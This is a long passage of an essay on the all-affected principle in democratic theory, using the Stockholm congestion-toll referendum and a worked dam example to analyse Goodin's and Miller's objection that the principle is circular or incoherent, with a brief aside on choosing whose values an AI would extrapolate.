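# Decision-dependence and the incoherence objection to the all-affected principle

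## The all-affected principle and the problem of who decides

In democratic theory, the all-affected principle, also called the all-affected interests principle, holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its supporters offer it as an answer to the democratic boundary problem, which Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, puts as the question of who should have a right to take part in which decisions. Political theorists call the group with that right the demos. Every account of democracy refers to a demos, and a vote that follows all the proper procedures can still be undemocratic if the wrong people cast it. Critics reply that the principle cannot identify the right people, because whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes.

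### A vote needs voters

In January 2006 Stockholm began to charge most drivers who crossed a ring of toll points around the inner city. Each weekday crossing cost 10 to 20 Swedish crowns, up to 60 crowns a day. The trial ran until the end of July, and in September city residents voted on whether to make the charge permanent. It passed by 52 percent to 48, as Hårsman and Quigley (2010) report in *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing*. The city had about 771,000 inhabitants and the metropolitan region 1,890,000. Suburban commuters who drove into the centre also paid the toll, but they had no vote on it.

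Suburban politicians objected strongly. According to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, 14 of the 25 other municipalities in Greater Stockholm held their own referendums, on a somewhat different question. The Social Democratic government had made no provision for consulting the suburbs and regarded these ballots as irrelevant, according to an interview in Streetsblog NYC's *Stockholm Votes for Congestion Charge and Its Opponents* (2006). A majority of all votes cast in the county were against the charge. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, point out that this total overstates the opposition, because the municipalities that held a vote were in general more hostile to the charge than the whole county. A single county-wide vote might have gone either way, so it is unclear whether the choice of electorate settled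 the result.

Still, a reasonable person could have argued for at least two electorates, and counting votes could not settle which one to use. If Stockholm had first held a referendum on who should vote, someone would have had to decide who could vote in that one, and so on without end. David Miller, a political theorist whose paper appears in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), concludes from this regress that a democracy cannot constitute itself, because some rule about membership has to be in place before it can operate.

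Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 article named the problem, thought that democratic theory could not solve it, and the American political scientist Robert Dahl largely agreed. Arrhenius thinks they gave up too early. One can treat democracy as a method of reaching decisions that serves some further ideal, such as general welfare. That ideal then determines who should vote (for instance, whichever electorate best promotes welfare), and it is no criticism of the method that it cannot do this by itself. Or one can treat democracy as an ideal in its own right, concerned with the fair distribution of power. Whelan's challenge then has force, because such an ideal ought to include some account of who should get power. Arrhenius takes the second view and proposes the all-affected principle as that account.

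States usually let only their own citizens vote. Arrhenius objects that national borders don't match where the effects of a decision fall. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant on the coast facing Copenhagen, and all of the city lies within 40 kilometres of it. The Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident, yet they had hardly any democratic influence over the plant's location or operation.

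Changing who can vote is only one way to deal with a case like this. Miller distinguishes the constituency (who takes part) from the domain (where and to whom the decisions apply) and the scope (which matters the body may decide). Stockholm could have given commuters a vote or exempted them from the toll, or the government could have handed the question to a body elected by the county. Most writers apply the all-affected principle to the constituency and treat the domain and scope as settled.

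### What the principle says and why it attracts people

Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government". In a 2007 article that did much to revive the subject, Robert Goodin put it more briefly as "all affected interests should have a say". Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey wrote in 2010 that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren 2017) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law in the Justinian Code: "what touches all must be approved by all".

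Warren traces the principle's appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for. People want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, and without one they are at the mercy of forces they can do little to control. Fung and Gray (2024) recall in *The All-Affected Principle* that Dahl found the same intuition in the slogan "No taxation without representation". The principle also explains why it was wrong to deny women the vote, since parliaments made laws that deeply affected them.

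The all-affected principle also has sensible implications about whom to leave out. Arrhenius observes that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, because it makes no relevant difference to them. If the teachers in Waco used a hair spray that destroyed the ozone layer, that might well be the Icelanders' business. Existing arrangements follow this pattern to some extent, since local councils decide local matters and national parliaments decide national ones.

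However, not every effect can count. Warren discusses Robert Nozick's story of several people who wish to marry a woman who loves somebody else. Her choice affects all of the suitors, perhaps badly, but nobody thinks they should have a vote on it. Warren therefore counts only effects on a person's self-determination and self-development, so that the principle can never allow some people to make an essential life choice for another. Arrhenius instead uses the term "relevantly affected" and leaves the measure of relevance for further work. Either way, nobody can apply the principle without a theory of which interests matter.

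Miller goes further and doubts that having interests at stake usually gives someone a right to take part. He considers two reasons why it might. The first is that taking part might help her protect those interests, but a minority can have the vote and lose every time. The second is that it might be illegitimate to impose a decision on her without a procedure in which she can put her case. Miller thinks she can usually demand only that those who decide give her interests due consideration, which is less than participation. When a claim to take part is justified, he finds that a rival principle generally explains it better.

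The rival all-subjected principle gives a say to those whom the law or decision binds. A suburban driver would have a claim to vote on the Stockholm toll because the law obliges her to pay it, but someone who only lost trade because of the toll would not.

### Who, how much and in what form

The published wordings of the principle address different questions. Dahl and Goodin specify who gets a say, while Brighouse and Fleurbaey also specify how much say each person gets. The terms "participate", "have a say" and "power" also differ in what people receive, which could be a vote, a veto or only a hearing. An objection to one version may therefore not apply to another.

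Fung and Gray describe two ways to allocate influence. Everyone whose interests a decision affects beyond some threshold could have an equal vote, or influence could rise in proportion to the effect. The choice would have made a considerable difference in Stockholm, where a commuter who crossed the ring twice each workday at peak hours paid 40 crowns a day, while an inner-city resident who never drove paid nothing and gained quieter streets. Under the proportional version, the commuter might deserve more power than the resident. Under the threshold version, they would have one vote each, or one of them would have none. Dahl was uneasy about proportionality because it suggests that people who pay more tax should have more voice. Fung and Gray reply that familiar institutions already work somewhat like this. For example, a school's parent–teacher association admits the parents and teachers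 of that school, not the whole neighbourhood.

Proportionality has the formal advantage that a rule for how much power each person gets also settles who gets any. A person with nothing at stake receives no power, so the rule needs no line between people who are affected enough and people who are not. Arrhenius understands the principle in this expansive sense. He allows that one could confine it to the question of who gets power and let another principle distribute influence, but he notes that much of the criticism concerns the expansive version.

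Voting is the most obvious way to have a say, but there are stronger and weaker forms. The Roman maxim, read literally, gives every person a veto, which is far more than a vote. Among the weaker forms, Fung and Gray mention a right to speak before a council and a duty on decision-makers to review the effects of their actions. Warren adds protest, representation by advocacy groups and the ability to leave. The suburban referendums of 2006 are also among the weaker forms. They let people state a view, but only the city's ballot decided what happened to the charge, so Hårsman and Quigley class the suburban results as mere "stated preferences".

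The principle's plausibility depends heavily on how strong a say it promises. Miller gives the example of a committee filling a post. The applicants may have more at stake than anyone else, and they should be able to present their credentials, but it would be absurd to give them seats on the committee. A defender can answer that presenting credentials is a kind of influence, so the applicants do have a say. Miller objects, rightly it seems, that this changes the meaning of "influence", which no longer involves taking part in the decision. The weaker reading makes the principle easier to accept, but it leaves the original problem unsolved because it doesn't settle who should sit on the committee.

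### When the affected depend on the outcome

All these versions assume that the people a decision affects can be listed in advance. Often they can, but an imaginary case that Arrhenius uses to criticise territorial borders also shows why this is not always possible. The United States government decides to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and has two sites to choose from. Fallout from a test above the Nevada desert would reach only American citizens, while the wind would carry fallout from a test next to the Mexican border only to Mexican citizens. The government holds a referendum among Americans, who vote by a vast majority for the border.

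Suppose an official wants to do better and send a ballot to everyone the decision affects, meaning everyone the fallout reaches. Her list should contain only Americans if Nevada wins and only Mexicans if the border site wins. She needs the list before the vote, but the correct list depends on the result.

This is an example of decision-dependence, which means that who is affected varies with the option chosen. It differs from uncertainty because better information would not remove it. Even if the official knows exactly where the wind will carry the fallout from each site, she still has two lists of affected people. Ordinary decisions can have the same feature. On one natural way of counting, a vote to keep the Stockholm toll affected the suburban commuters, while a vote to scrap it would not have, because they would have driven into town free of charge, as they had in 2005.

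Sending ballots to the people on both lists is the obvious remedy, but it changes the principle to include everyone who is possibly affected, meaning that at least one option on the agenda (the set of options between which the decision is made) would affect them. Some of these people will not be affected by the option that wins. Miller notes that the literature has not settled whether the principle covers the actually affected or the possibly affected, and that the wider reading rapidly increases the number of bodies in which any given person may claim a part.

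### Whose values an AI would serve

The question of who counts also arises for a proposal about advanced artificial intelligence. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, proposed that a sufficiently powerful system should take its goals from humanity's extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. It would do so only so far as the wishes of different people would come to agree. The proposal has some appeal because programmers who wrote down a list of values could easily get it wrong, and what people now want rests partly on ignorance and bad reasoning.

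Such a system would need an extrapolation base, the set of people or other beings whose volition it extrapolates. A base made up of the programmers could yield quite different goals from one made up of all living humans, and the base could also include animals or people not yet born. Someone has to choose the base before the system acts, just as someone had to draw up the electoral roll before Stockholm could vote.

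The designers might leave this to the system too, by instructing it to include whomever people would want to include if they knew more. But working out what people would want requires first settling which people to consider, so the regress that troubled Whelan begins again. The designers might instead tell the system to count everyone its actions will affect. Its actions depend on the values it serves, though, and those depend on whose volition it has extrapolated, so the designers would face the same problem as the official with her two lists.

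## The argument that the principle is incoherent

The official in the nuclear test case has two lists of affected people and can't tell which to use until the votes are counted. The political theorists Robert Goodin and David Miller have turned this difficulty into an objection to the all-affected principle itself. Goodin thinks the usual reading of the principle is logically incoherent, and Miller thinks it is circular.

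### Two versions of the objection

Goodin supports the principle. In his 2007 article he argues that electorates based on shared territory or history make sense mainly because people who live together tend to have interlinked interests, so it would be better to base the electorate on those interests directly. The principle is most commonly taken to cover everyone whose interests a decision actually affects. Goodin rejects this reading, and a blogger's reading notes, *Goodin, Robert. "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives"* (2021), give his reasons. Whose interests a decision actually affects depends on what people decide, which in turn depends on who belongs to the electorate. Choosing the electorate this way would therefore require a decision that itself requires an electorate.

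*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) illustrates the argument with two parties, A and B, and two options. The first option would significantly change A's situation and leave B's alone, and the second would do the reverse. If only actual effects count, then A alone should have made the decision if the first option is chosen, and B alone if the second is. Lagerspetz finds this paradoxical, because the choice seems to affect the interests of both parties whichever option is chosen.

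In Miller's 2009 version, which Arrhenius quotes, group X must choose between two policies, one that harms group Y and one that does not affect it. To find out whether the members of Y belong in the demos, "we have already to know which outcome will occur". Goodin's objection is about logic, whereas Miller's is about what someone would have to know. A good forecast could supply that knowledge but could not remove a contradiction.

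Some supporters of the principle think the usual reading withstands the objection. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the "all actually affected" wording against what he calls Goodin's "incoherence argument".

Goodin and Miller describe a loop within a single vote, in which the result determines who should have voted. This differs from Whelan's regress, in which each vote on who is affected needs an earlier vote and "no procedural escape is possible". Arrhenius replies to Whelan that nobody needs to vote on who is affected, because a theory of relevant interests and a study of the consequences can settle it. He points out that utilitarians don't use the utilitarian principle to determine what well-being is. This seems right, and it stops the regress at the first step. But it leaves the loop in place, because even an expert with a perfect theory of interests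 would report that the two options affect different sets of people.

### The premises

Spelled out in full, the argument of Goodin and Miller needs six premises:

1. A person should have a say in a decision if and only if the decision affects her interests.
2. Whose interests a decision affects depends only on the option that wins.
3. An option affects a person's interests if and only if it would leave her better or worse off than she is under the status quo.
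4. Judged in this way, the options on the agenda affect different people.
5. Which option wins depends on who has a say.
6. The principle must identify the people who should have a say before they decide.

The critic concludes that the principle cannot identify them.

The first premise is almost word for word how Angell and Huseby (2020) state the principle in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. The "if" makes it wrong to leave affected people out, and the "only if" makes it wrong to let unaffected people in. Most slogans mention only the first requirement, but Lagerspetz gives a good reason to include the second. Suppose that a decision affects a thousand people, and that a million others whom it doesn't significantly affect can also vote on it. The thousand can all vote, but the million can outvote them. If the principle is meant to let people govern their own lives,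 it has to exclude some people from voting.

The second premise adds to the principle. Angell and Huseby ask whether a decision must actually, probably or possibly affect someone's interests, but leave the question open.

The third premise is also an addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy illustrates what depends on it. Suppose that I am drowning in a pool and you decide to buy a candy bar instead of saving me. If your purchase doesn't affect me, because my situation is no different from before, then who is affected by a decision will often depend on who takes part in it, and the principle can't settle who should take part. The loop arises only for someone who holds that the purchase doesn't affect me.

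### An equation for the electorate

A little notation makes it possible to check whether the conclusion follows. Let S be any electorate, and let f(S) be the option that S would choose. For any option o, let A(o) be the set of people whom o would affect. Then A(f(S)) is the set of people affected by the choice that S would make. According to the first three premises, the right electorate satisfies

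S = A(f(S)).

In words, the people who vote must be exactly the people whom their decision affects. An electorate that meets this condition is self-consistent. Mathematicians call such an electorate a fixed point, because the procedure on the right-hand side returns the same set that went into it.

Circularity alone doesn't make a principle incoherent. The equation x = 6 − x defines x in terms of itself, and it has one solution, 3. The equation x = x² has two solutions, 0 and 1, and x = x + 1 has none. Goodin is right that the electorate and the decision depend on each other, but this leaves open whether there is one self-consistent electorate, several, or none.

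Even a small country contains an enormous number of possible electorates, but a self-consistent one has to be the set of people affected by some option on the agenda. There are therefore at most as many electorates to test as there are options. The people an option would affect are a self-consistent electorate if they would choose that option, or another that affects exactly the same people.

The nuclear test case has two candidates, the Americans and the Mexicans. Each group would presumably send the fallout to the other, so neither is self-consistent. Checking for self-consistency also shows that Lagerspetz's example is incomplete. If each option would burden the party it affects, A would choose the option that affects B, and B the one that affects A, so neither should decide alone. If each option would benefit the party it affects, each party would choose the option that affects itself,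 and either could legitimately decide alone.

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, complains that people who want to add a group to the electorate tend to assume that its presence will change the result in its favour. The existing majority may simply vote as it did before, or it may harden its position when new voices challenge it. So anyone who wants to solve the boundary problem needs a theory of how a given body turns its members' interests and opinions into decisions. Solving the equation requires such a theory too, because f(S) depends on what each candidate electorate S would do.

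### Three votes on a dam

The following cases were constructed for this report as an illustration. Town X has five inhabitants, who must either build a new dam or repair their old one. Building would affect the town and village Y, which lies downstream, while repair would affect only the town. Everyone votes for the option that is better for her, and a simple majority decides. An effect here is a change from the status quo, though that baseline is contestable.

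The electorate could be the five townspeople, since repair affects only them, or everyone in the town and the village, since building affects them all.

Suppose the new dam would harm all eight villagers, and all five townspeople want to build it. If only the townspeople vote, they choose to build, five to none. This harms the villagers, so they should have had a vote. If all thirteen people vote, repair wins by eight to five. But repair doesn't affect the villagers, so including them was wrong. Excluding them leads back to building, so no electorate consists of exactly the people its decision affects.

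Suppose instead that the eight villagers would gain from a new dam, while the town prefers to repair the old one. Voting alone, the town chooses repair, which affects only the town, so this electorate is self-consistent. Voting together, the town and village choose eight to five to build the new dam, which affects all thirteen people, so the larger electorate is also self-consistent.

Finally, suppose that the village has only three inhabitants, that the new dam would harm them, and that the town wants to build it. If only the five townspeople vote, they build, and the three villagers are wrongly left out. If all eight people vote, they still build, by five to three. Building affects all eight, so of these two electorates only the larger is self-consistent.

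| The village | The town votes alone | Town and village vote together | Self-consistent electorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people, harmed by building | Builds 5–0, affecting both places | Repair 8–5, affecting only the town | None |
| Eight people, helped by building | Repairs 5–0, affecting only the town | Build 8–5, affecting both places | Both |
| Three people, harmed by building | Builds 5–0, affecting both places | Build 5–3, affecting both places | Only town and village together |

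The two villages of eight differ because one would be harmed and the other would gain. People whom an option would harm vote it down and so remove themselves from the set of affected people, while people who would gain vote it through and so put themselves into the set. The residents of the village of three would also like to defeat the option, but they have too few votes.

More generally, when two options affect different people, exactly one candidate electorate is self-consistent if, and only if, both candidates would choose the same option. Each candidate consists of the people whom one of the options affects, and it is self-consistent only if it would choose that option. If both would build, the people affected by building are self-consistent and the people affected by repair are not. If the candidates would choose differently, either each chooses the option that affects it and both are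 self-consistent, or each chooses the other option and neither is.

When there are two such options, the principle therefore picks out a single electorate only if the candidate electorates would reach the same result. The answer can still have some value, since the three villagers would lose the vote but would at least get a chance to put their case to the town. However, people usually argue about who should vote because they expect different electorates to decide differently, and in those disputes this version of the principle never gives a unique answer.

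The Stockholm toll may have been such a dispute. If effects are measured against the traffic of 2005, keeping the toll affected city residents and suburban commuters, and scrapping it would have affected nobody. Since an empty electorate can't decide anything, only the residents and commuters together could have been a self-consistent electorate. They were one if they would have voted to keep the toll, but if they would have voted to scrap it, there was none. A joint vote might have gone either way, so nobody can say whether the principle picked out an electorate in Stockholm.

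### Three different charges

Critics who call the principle incoherent can mean at least three things: that it leads to a contradiction, that it fails to give a definite answer, or that nobody can use it before the vote. Each village example supports a different charge.

Only the example of the village of eight that would suffer from the dam supports the charge of contradiction. In that example, the principle sets a condition that no electorate can meet, given what the townspeople and villagers want. Even an official who knew exactly how everyone would vote would find that both electorates were wrong. But the principle still doesn't contradict itself in the way that "all bachelors are married" does.

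A defender might reply that an ideal can be worth having even if nobody can fully achieve it. Arrhenius makes this point in answer to the complaint that the principle would need a new electorate for every decision, and says that democrats can compare real procedures by how closely they approximate the ideal. But approximation requires some measure of closeness, as Lagerspetz points out, and there is no obvious one in the dam example. An electorate of the town alone wrongly omits eight people, and an electorate of the town and village together wrongly includes the same eight. It is plausible that leaving out people whom a decision harms is worse than including people it doesn't affect, but this requires a further judgement about which half of the "if and only if" matters more.

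Goodin would go further and drop the second half, because he thinks it never does any harm to include people whom a decision doesn't affect. As Lagerspetz reports the argument, a million voters with nothing at stake would vote more or less at random. About 500,000 would choose each side, their votes would cancel out, and the people with something at stake would still determine the result. Without its second half, the principle would require only that the electorate contain everyone whom its decision affects. In the notation above, A(f(S)) must be a subset of S. The thirteen people in the town and village satisfy this weaker condition, so the contradiction disappears.

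Lagerspetz objects that real voters don't behave like this, since they often vote on trivial or mistaken interests, or out of old prejudices. The villagers present a different problem for Goodin's argument. They have excellent reasons for their votes, and those votes don't cancel out, because the villagers vote as a bloc and defeat the new dam. Yet repair then leaves them as they were. The natural reason to include them is that the new dam would have harmed them if built, which appeals to a possible effect rather than an actual one. The weaker condition also admits far too much, because an electorate of everyone on Earth always satisfies it.

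The village of eight that would gain from the dam supports the charge of indeterminacy. If the town votes alone, it chooses repair, which affects nobody else. If all thirteen vote, they choose to build, which affects them all. Each electorate contains exactly the people affected by its own decision, so the principle gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Whoever draws up the electoral roll therefore determines whether the dam is built. This is less serious than a contradiction, since one could add a rule for such cases (for instance, that the larger electorate should vote), but that rule, rather than the principle, would then settle who decides.

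The village of three supports only the charge that the principle is useless in advance, the one closest to what Miller says in 2009. There is exactly one right electorate, but an official can identify it only if she knows that the town and village together would vote to build. She could often find this out, for example by taking a poll. Miller's argument is therefore weaker than it looks in a case like this, where the circle has a single solution and the official can find it using ordinary evidence. This is still an awkward way to run a democracy, because an official who knows how each possible electorate would vote already knows what she is supposed to learn from the vote.

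Goodin's charge of incoherence is therefore true of only some agendas. With two options, it is true when each candidate electorate would choose the option that affects the other electorate. Such agendas need not be unusual. A factory town that wants to dump its waste in a river, and a larger population downstream that would vote to stop it, have the same structure as the town and the village of eight. Defenders cannot set these cases aside if Arrhenius is right that a normative ideal, unlike a practical rule, should apply to everything in its domain without exception. A single case in which nobody can satisfy the principle would then show that the version built on the first three premises needs to change.

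### Which premise to give up

Goodin himself gives up the second premise, that only the winning option counts, and would include everyone who is possibly affected. The village then belongs in the electorate in all three dam cases, because building the dam was possible whether or not that option won.

Arrhenius instead gives up the third premise, the comparison with the status quo. He counts someone as affected if the options differ in value for her. The villagers are better off under one option than under the other, so they are affected however the vote goes. The second premise then makes no difference, because the comparison between the options is the same whichever one wins. For the dam, Goodin and Arrhenius reach the same electorate for different reasons. Other disputes about the third premise concern which baseline to use if not the status quo.

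Writers who would weight votes by the probability and size of an effect also reject the second premise, because they count the effects of options that may lose. They revise the first premise too, by letting some people have more say than others. The villagers could then have more or less influence than the townspeople, depending on how much the dam would change each group's lives.

The principle might also express a duty to justify decisions to the people they affect. Someone who reads it this way rejects the first premise as a rule about who votes. She can also reject the sixth, since the town could build its dam first and then work out whom it owes a justification.

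Others reject only the sixth premise, and use the principle to judge an electorate after the event. That would solve the case of the village of three, where the only difficulty was identifying the right electorate in time, but not the case of the eight villagers whom the dam would harm, because there both electorates are still wrong in hindsight.

The fourth and fifth premises are claims about particular decisions, and either can be false. If every option affects everyone, the fourth is false and no loop arises. The fifth is false for the village of three, since the new dam wins with or without its votes. But a defender of the principle can't rely much on cases like this, because people mostly want a say in decisions that their say might change.

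## Including everyone who might possibly be affected

Goodin's remedy makes the test independent of the vote's result. An official can decide whether the village belongs on the electoral roll by asking what each option would do to the village if it won, without predicting what the town will choose. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin gives a say to everyone who "probably will be affected by any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". He accepts that this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

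In this formula, "possible" applies to the decision, and "probably" applies to its effect on a person once the voters have made it. Goodin sets no minimum for how likely a decision must be. A person therefore gets a vote if a very unlikely decision would certainly harm them, but may not get one if a likely decision has only a small chance of harming them. On a strict reading, the risk of an accident at Barsebäck gave the people of Copenhagen no claim to a say over the plant, because an accident was improbable. One could reply that living with the risk already affected them, but the formula doesn't specify whether that counts.

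### From the winning option to every possible agenda

The narrowest reading counts only the people whom the winning option affects, and it produces the loop. A wider reading counts everyone whom at least one option on the agenda would affect. If O is the agenda, the electorate is

E(O) = the union of the sets A(o), for every option o in O.

This formula doesn't include f(S), the choice that the electorate would make, so the loop disappears. The Stockholm commuters, for example, get a vote whether or not the electorate keeps the toll.

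Such an electorate can still be small. A vote between a new dam and repairs leaves out everyone beyond the town and the village. Counting possible rather than actual effects therefore produces a global electorate only if we also count options that nobody has put on the agenda.

The reason for taking it is that someone has to draw up the agenda, and that decision also affects people. Suppose the eight villagers would gain from a new dam, but the town alone decides what goes on the ballot. It lists two ways of repairing the old dam, neither of which affects the village, so the town is the right electorate for its own ballot. If the town and village drew up the ballot together, the villagers would add the new dam, and all thirteen people would be the right electorate. So there are again two self-consistent electorates.

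Now suppose the new dam would harm the villagers. The town alone would put the dam on the ballot, so the villagers should have helped set the ballot. But if all thirteen set it, they would keep the dam off by eight votes to five, and the villagers would then have no claim to take part. So no electorate is self-consistent. The circularity now arises in setting the agenda rather than in the vote, because the agenda depends on the group S that sets it. The condition becomes S = E(O(S)), which has the same form as the equation for the people actually affected.

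Counting every possible agenda removes this loop too, since the range of possible agendas doesn't depend on who adopts one. Lagerspetz quotes Goodin's 2007 conclusion that the right to vote should ideally extend to all human beings and cover "any proposal or any proposal for proposals".

Some theorists include only the people affected by options actually on the agenda, which keeps the electorate small. But whoever controls the agenda then controls the electorate as well. If a town clerk removed the new dam from the ballot, eight villagers would lose their votes, and they would have no standing to complain, because the remaining options didn't affect them. Goodin lists who sets the agenda among the questions democrats must worry about before anyone counts votes. If people have a claim to a say over decisions that affect them, it is hard to see why the decision about what goes on the agenda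 should be an exception.

Even a small town could affect anyone in the world because, as Lagerspetz explains, any resource spent on one purpose, even a dollar or an hour, could have gone to another. Suppose the town has $1,000 to spare. It could send the money to any one of about eight billion people. Each option would affect only the town and one recipient, but together the options cover everyone alive. So the electorate becomes universal, even though the town has little power and no single option does very much.

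### An absurdity or a conclusion to accept

Goodin wrote in 2007 that "we should give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere". Lagerspetz expects many readers to think this refutes the all-affected principle.

Dahl anticipated something like it in 1970. He called the all-affected principle very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but four pages later he wondered whether it had opened "Pandora's box". A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be able to take part in United States elections because the results affected them so profoundly. Dahl told his readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd, as Goodin recalls in a chapter of Bowman's volume.

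Goodin suspects that people who reject votes for foreigners are protecting a privilege, much as middle-class voters in nineteenth-century Britain lost interest in reform once they had the vote themselves. This is a reason to distrust their rejection, but it doesn't show that foreigners should have votes.

Goodin's better argument is against the alternative, which he calls the communitarian view. On that view, history or shared sentiment determines who belongs to the demos, and democratic theory has no bearing on the question. Goodin thinks the real absurdity is that a community in which one person in a thousand can vote would then be no worse, on democratic grounds, than one in which every adult can, and that it would have been a mistake to campaign for women's suffrage in the name of democracy.

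That is a good objection to the communitarian view, but there are other views between the two. The all-subjected principle also explains why it was wrong to deny women the vote. Goodin replies that it would widen the franchise too, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism from abroad. But this gives foreigners at most a vote on those particular laws. It doesn't give Icelanders a vote on the school curriculum in Waco. Goodin's own formula does, because the school board could in theory spend its budget on something that mattered to Iceland. The all-affected principle was attractive partly because it left the Icelanders out, and the universal version loses that advantage.

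Goodin again answers that the random votes of people with nothing at stake cancel out, but they do so only approximately. Among N random votes, the typical gap between the two sides is about the square root of N. In the earlier example of a thousand affected voters and a million others, that gap is about 1,000 votes. Even if the thousand all agreed, they would win only about 84 percent of the time. If they divided 600 to 400, the 600 would win about 58 percent of the time. With eight billion random voters, the typical gap is almost 90,000, and a vote on the dam would be little better than a coin toss.

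The extra voters would be harmless if they abstained, and Lagerspetz points out that people with literally no interest at stake would do so. But he thinks the argument proves too much. If adding voters never did any harm, a large group could annex a small one without wronging it, as long as the small group's members kept their votes. Demands for secession or local autonomy within a democracy would also be pointless.

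### Substitutes for a global vote

Goodin doesn't expect a global electorate any time soon. Existing states and differences of language stand in the way, and he allows that aiming for one may even be morally undesirable while people's sympathy for distant strangers is so limited. He therefore needs an account of what a smaller demos owes to the people it leaves out.

One answer is to limit what the electorate may decide. The principle requires a vote "or equivalent protections" for affected interests, and Goodin develops the idea of equivalent protections for future generations, who can't vote. Guardianship works reasonably well for children, because parents know and care about them, but it works less well over 300 years. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin gives 256, the figure for the eighth), and nobody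 can take a special interest in each of them. Goodin would instead write duties to the future into law, perhaps with a commissioner who can bring complaints when the government breaches them. A majority that ignored these duties would be acting undemocratically, even if it had followed every procedure.

The same reasoning supports limits on what a town may do to living outsiders. A town that can't or won't let the village vote might have no right to build a dam that floods it. Or the town could be allowed to build the dam if it compensates the villagers. Neither rule brings back the loop, because an official can work out whether the dam would harm the village without knowing who will vote.

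Both rules give the villagers less than a vote would. Someone else decides what counts as harm and how much a flooded field is worth. Neither rule helps the village of eight that would have gained from a new dam and could have got it with a vote. If the town chooses repair, those villagers are no worse off than before, so the town has broken no limit and owes no compensation.

Goodin, in *Global democracy* (2010), suggests that such protections may also be the place to start. He points out that limits on arbitrary rule and ways of holding rulers to account came before Britain's Reform Acts, which extended the franchise very late in the growth of domestic democracy. Critics dismiss a worldwide vote as unrealistic because they picture something like the Reform Acts, but global democracy could develop in the same order.

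In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin later tries to explain why territorial electorates seemed right in the first place. He observes that people who live near each other tend to interact more often, more deeply, more predictably and over a wider range of matters than people who live far apart, so they have good reason to make some decisions jointly. Standing rules also save them from bargaining over every dispute, just as employing staff saves a firm from hiring someone new for each task. Neither reason depends on distance as such. In a closed society, such as an idealized Japan before Commodore Perry's arrival in the 1850s, nearness would pick out the same electorate as the all-affected principle. Goodin argues that it no longer does, now that states wage war far from home and dump farm surpluses on foreign markets.

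Goodin proposes adding a higher tier of government in which outsiders would have a vote if a state's policies affect them or its laws bind them. Local bodies would still decide local matters. Each person would have a single vote for representatives at the higher tier, because he assumes that those with more at stake in one matter will have less at stake in another. He concedes that stakes might not balance out this way for a body with a narrow task, such as a water board.

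This is much more moderate than having everyone vote on everything, and it fits awkwardly with the formula about any possible agenda. If the town's spare money could go to anyone on Earth, no decision about how to spend it is purely local. Goodin can leave the dam to the town and village only by relying on a separate principle of decentralization, under which local bodies should handle whatever they can handle effectively.

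The two positions can perhaps be reconciled. Everyone in the world could vote on which kinds of decision belong to which tier, and local electorates could then decide local matters. This would give everyone a say over the agenda without requiring a global vote on every dam. But the principle of decentralization would then mostly determine who votes on the dam.

### Whether the rule still draws boundaries

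Miller's charge of circularity and Goodin's universal electorate together form a dilemma. If defenders of the principle count actual effects, they can't say who should vote until they know who wins. If they count possible effects, they have to include everyone, and the principle no longer separates one demos from another. Miller concludes that theorists should look elsewhere and, according to Bowman, would have them ask how political equality and solidarity bear on the problem.

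The dilemma is not quite complete, because an electorate based on the actual agenda is neither circular nor universal once that agenda is fixed. The dilemma counts against this electorate only if the argument about who sets the agenda succeeds.

Lagerspetz accepts that argument and reaches a harsher verdict than Miller. He thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it can't help people decide where to draw the boundaries between decision-making bodies, which is what they wanted the principle for. It implies that ideally there would be no boundaries. Since boundaries are unavoidable in practice, people still need another way to draw them.

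A defender could reply that "everyone" is a good answer to the question of who should vote, just as it is an informative answer to the question of whose suffering matters morally, where it rules out a great deal. *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, 2021) helps to show what such an answer achieves by distinguishing three questions that theorists often conflate: whether a demos can be democratic if no earlier democratic vote established it, whether the concept of democracy implies who belongs, and whether the values that make democracy desirable imply who belongs. Goodin's principle addresses the third question. If democracy matters because it protects people's interests, the principle extends that protection to everyone whose interests might be affected.

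This reply solves only half of the boundary problem, which is who should take part in which decisions. It gives the same answer for every decision, so in Miller's terms the principle fixes the constituency but leaves the scope open. As Lagerspetz says, even the most ardent cosmopolitans don't want a world government to decide everything. If everyone belonged to the demos, we would still have to settle which decisions to leave to Stockholm and which to Waco.

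Perhaps the universal electorate could guide those choices as an unattainable ideal, in the way that Arrhenius thinks utilitarians can judge rules of thumb by how much welfare they produce. Lagerspetz rejects the comparison because utilitarians can compare amounts of welfare, while democrats have no measure of how close an electorate comes to the ideal.

Lagerspetz considers a decision that affects all of humankind but that humankind can't practically make. It doesn't follow that a state should make it rather than a town, because the obstacles that rule out a global vote, such as distance or the number of voters, may also count against a national vote.

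Suppose we supplied the missing measure by counting the people an electorate wrongly leaves out. If everyone on Earth has a claim, a larger electorate would always come closer to the ideal than a smaller one inside it. Texas should then decide the curriculum in Waco, or better still, the United States should. Few people who like the all-affected principle would want that result. To avoid it, they would have to say that some of the excluded have stronger claims than others, for example because they have more at stake. That is reasonable, but Goodin's formula doesn't provide for it.

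### Which possibilities count

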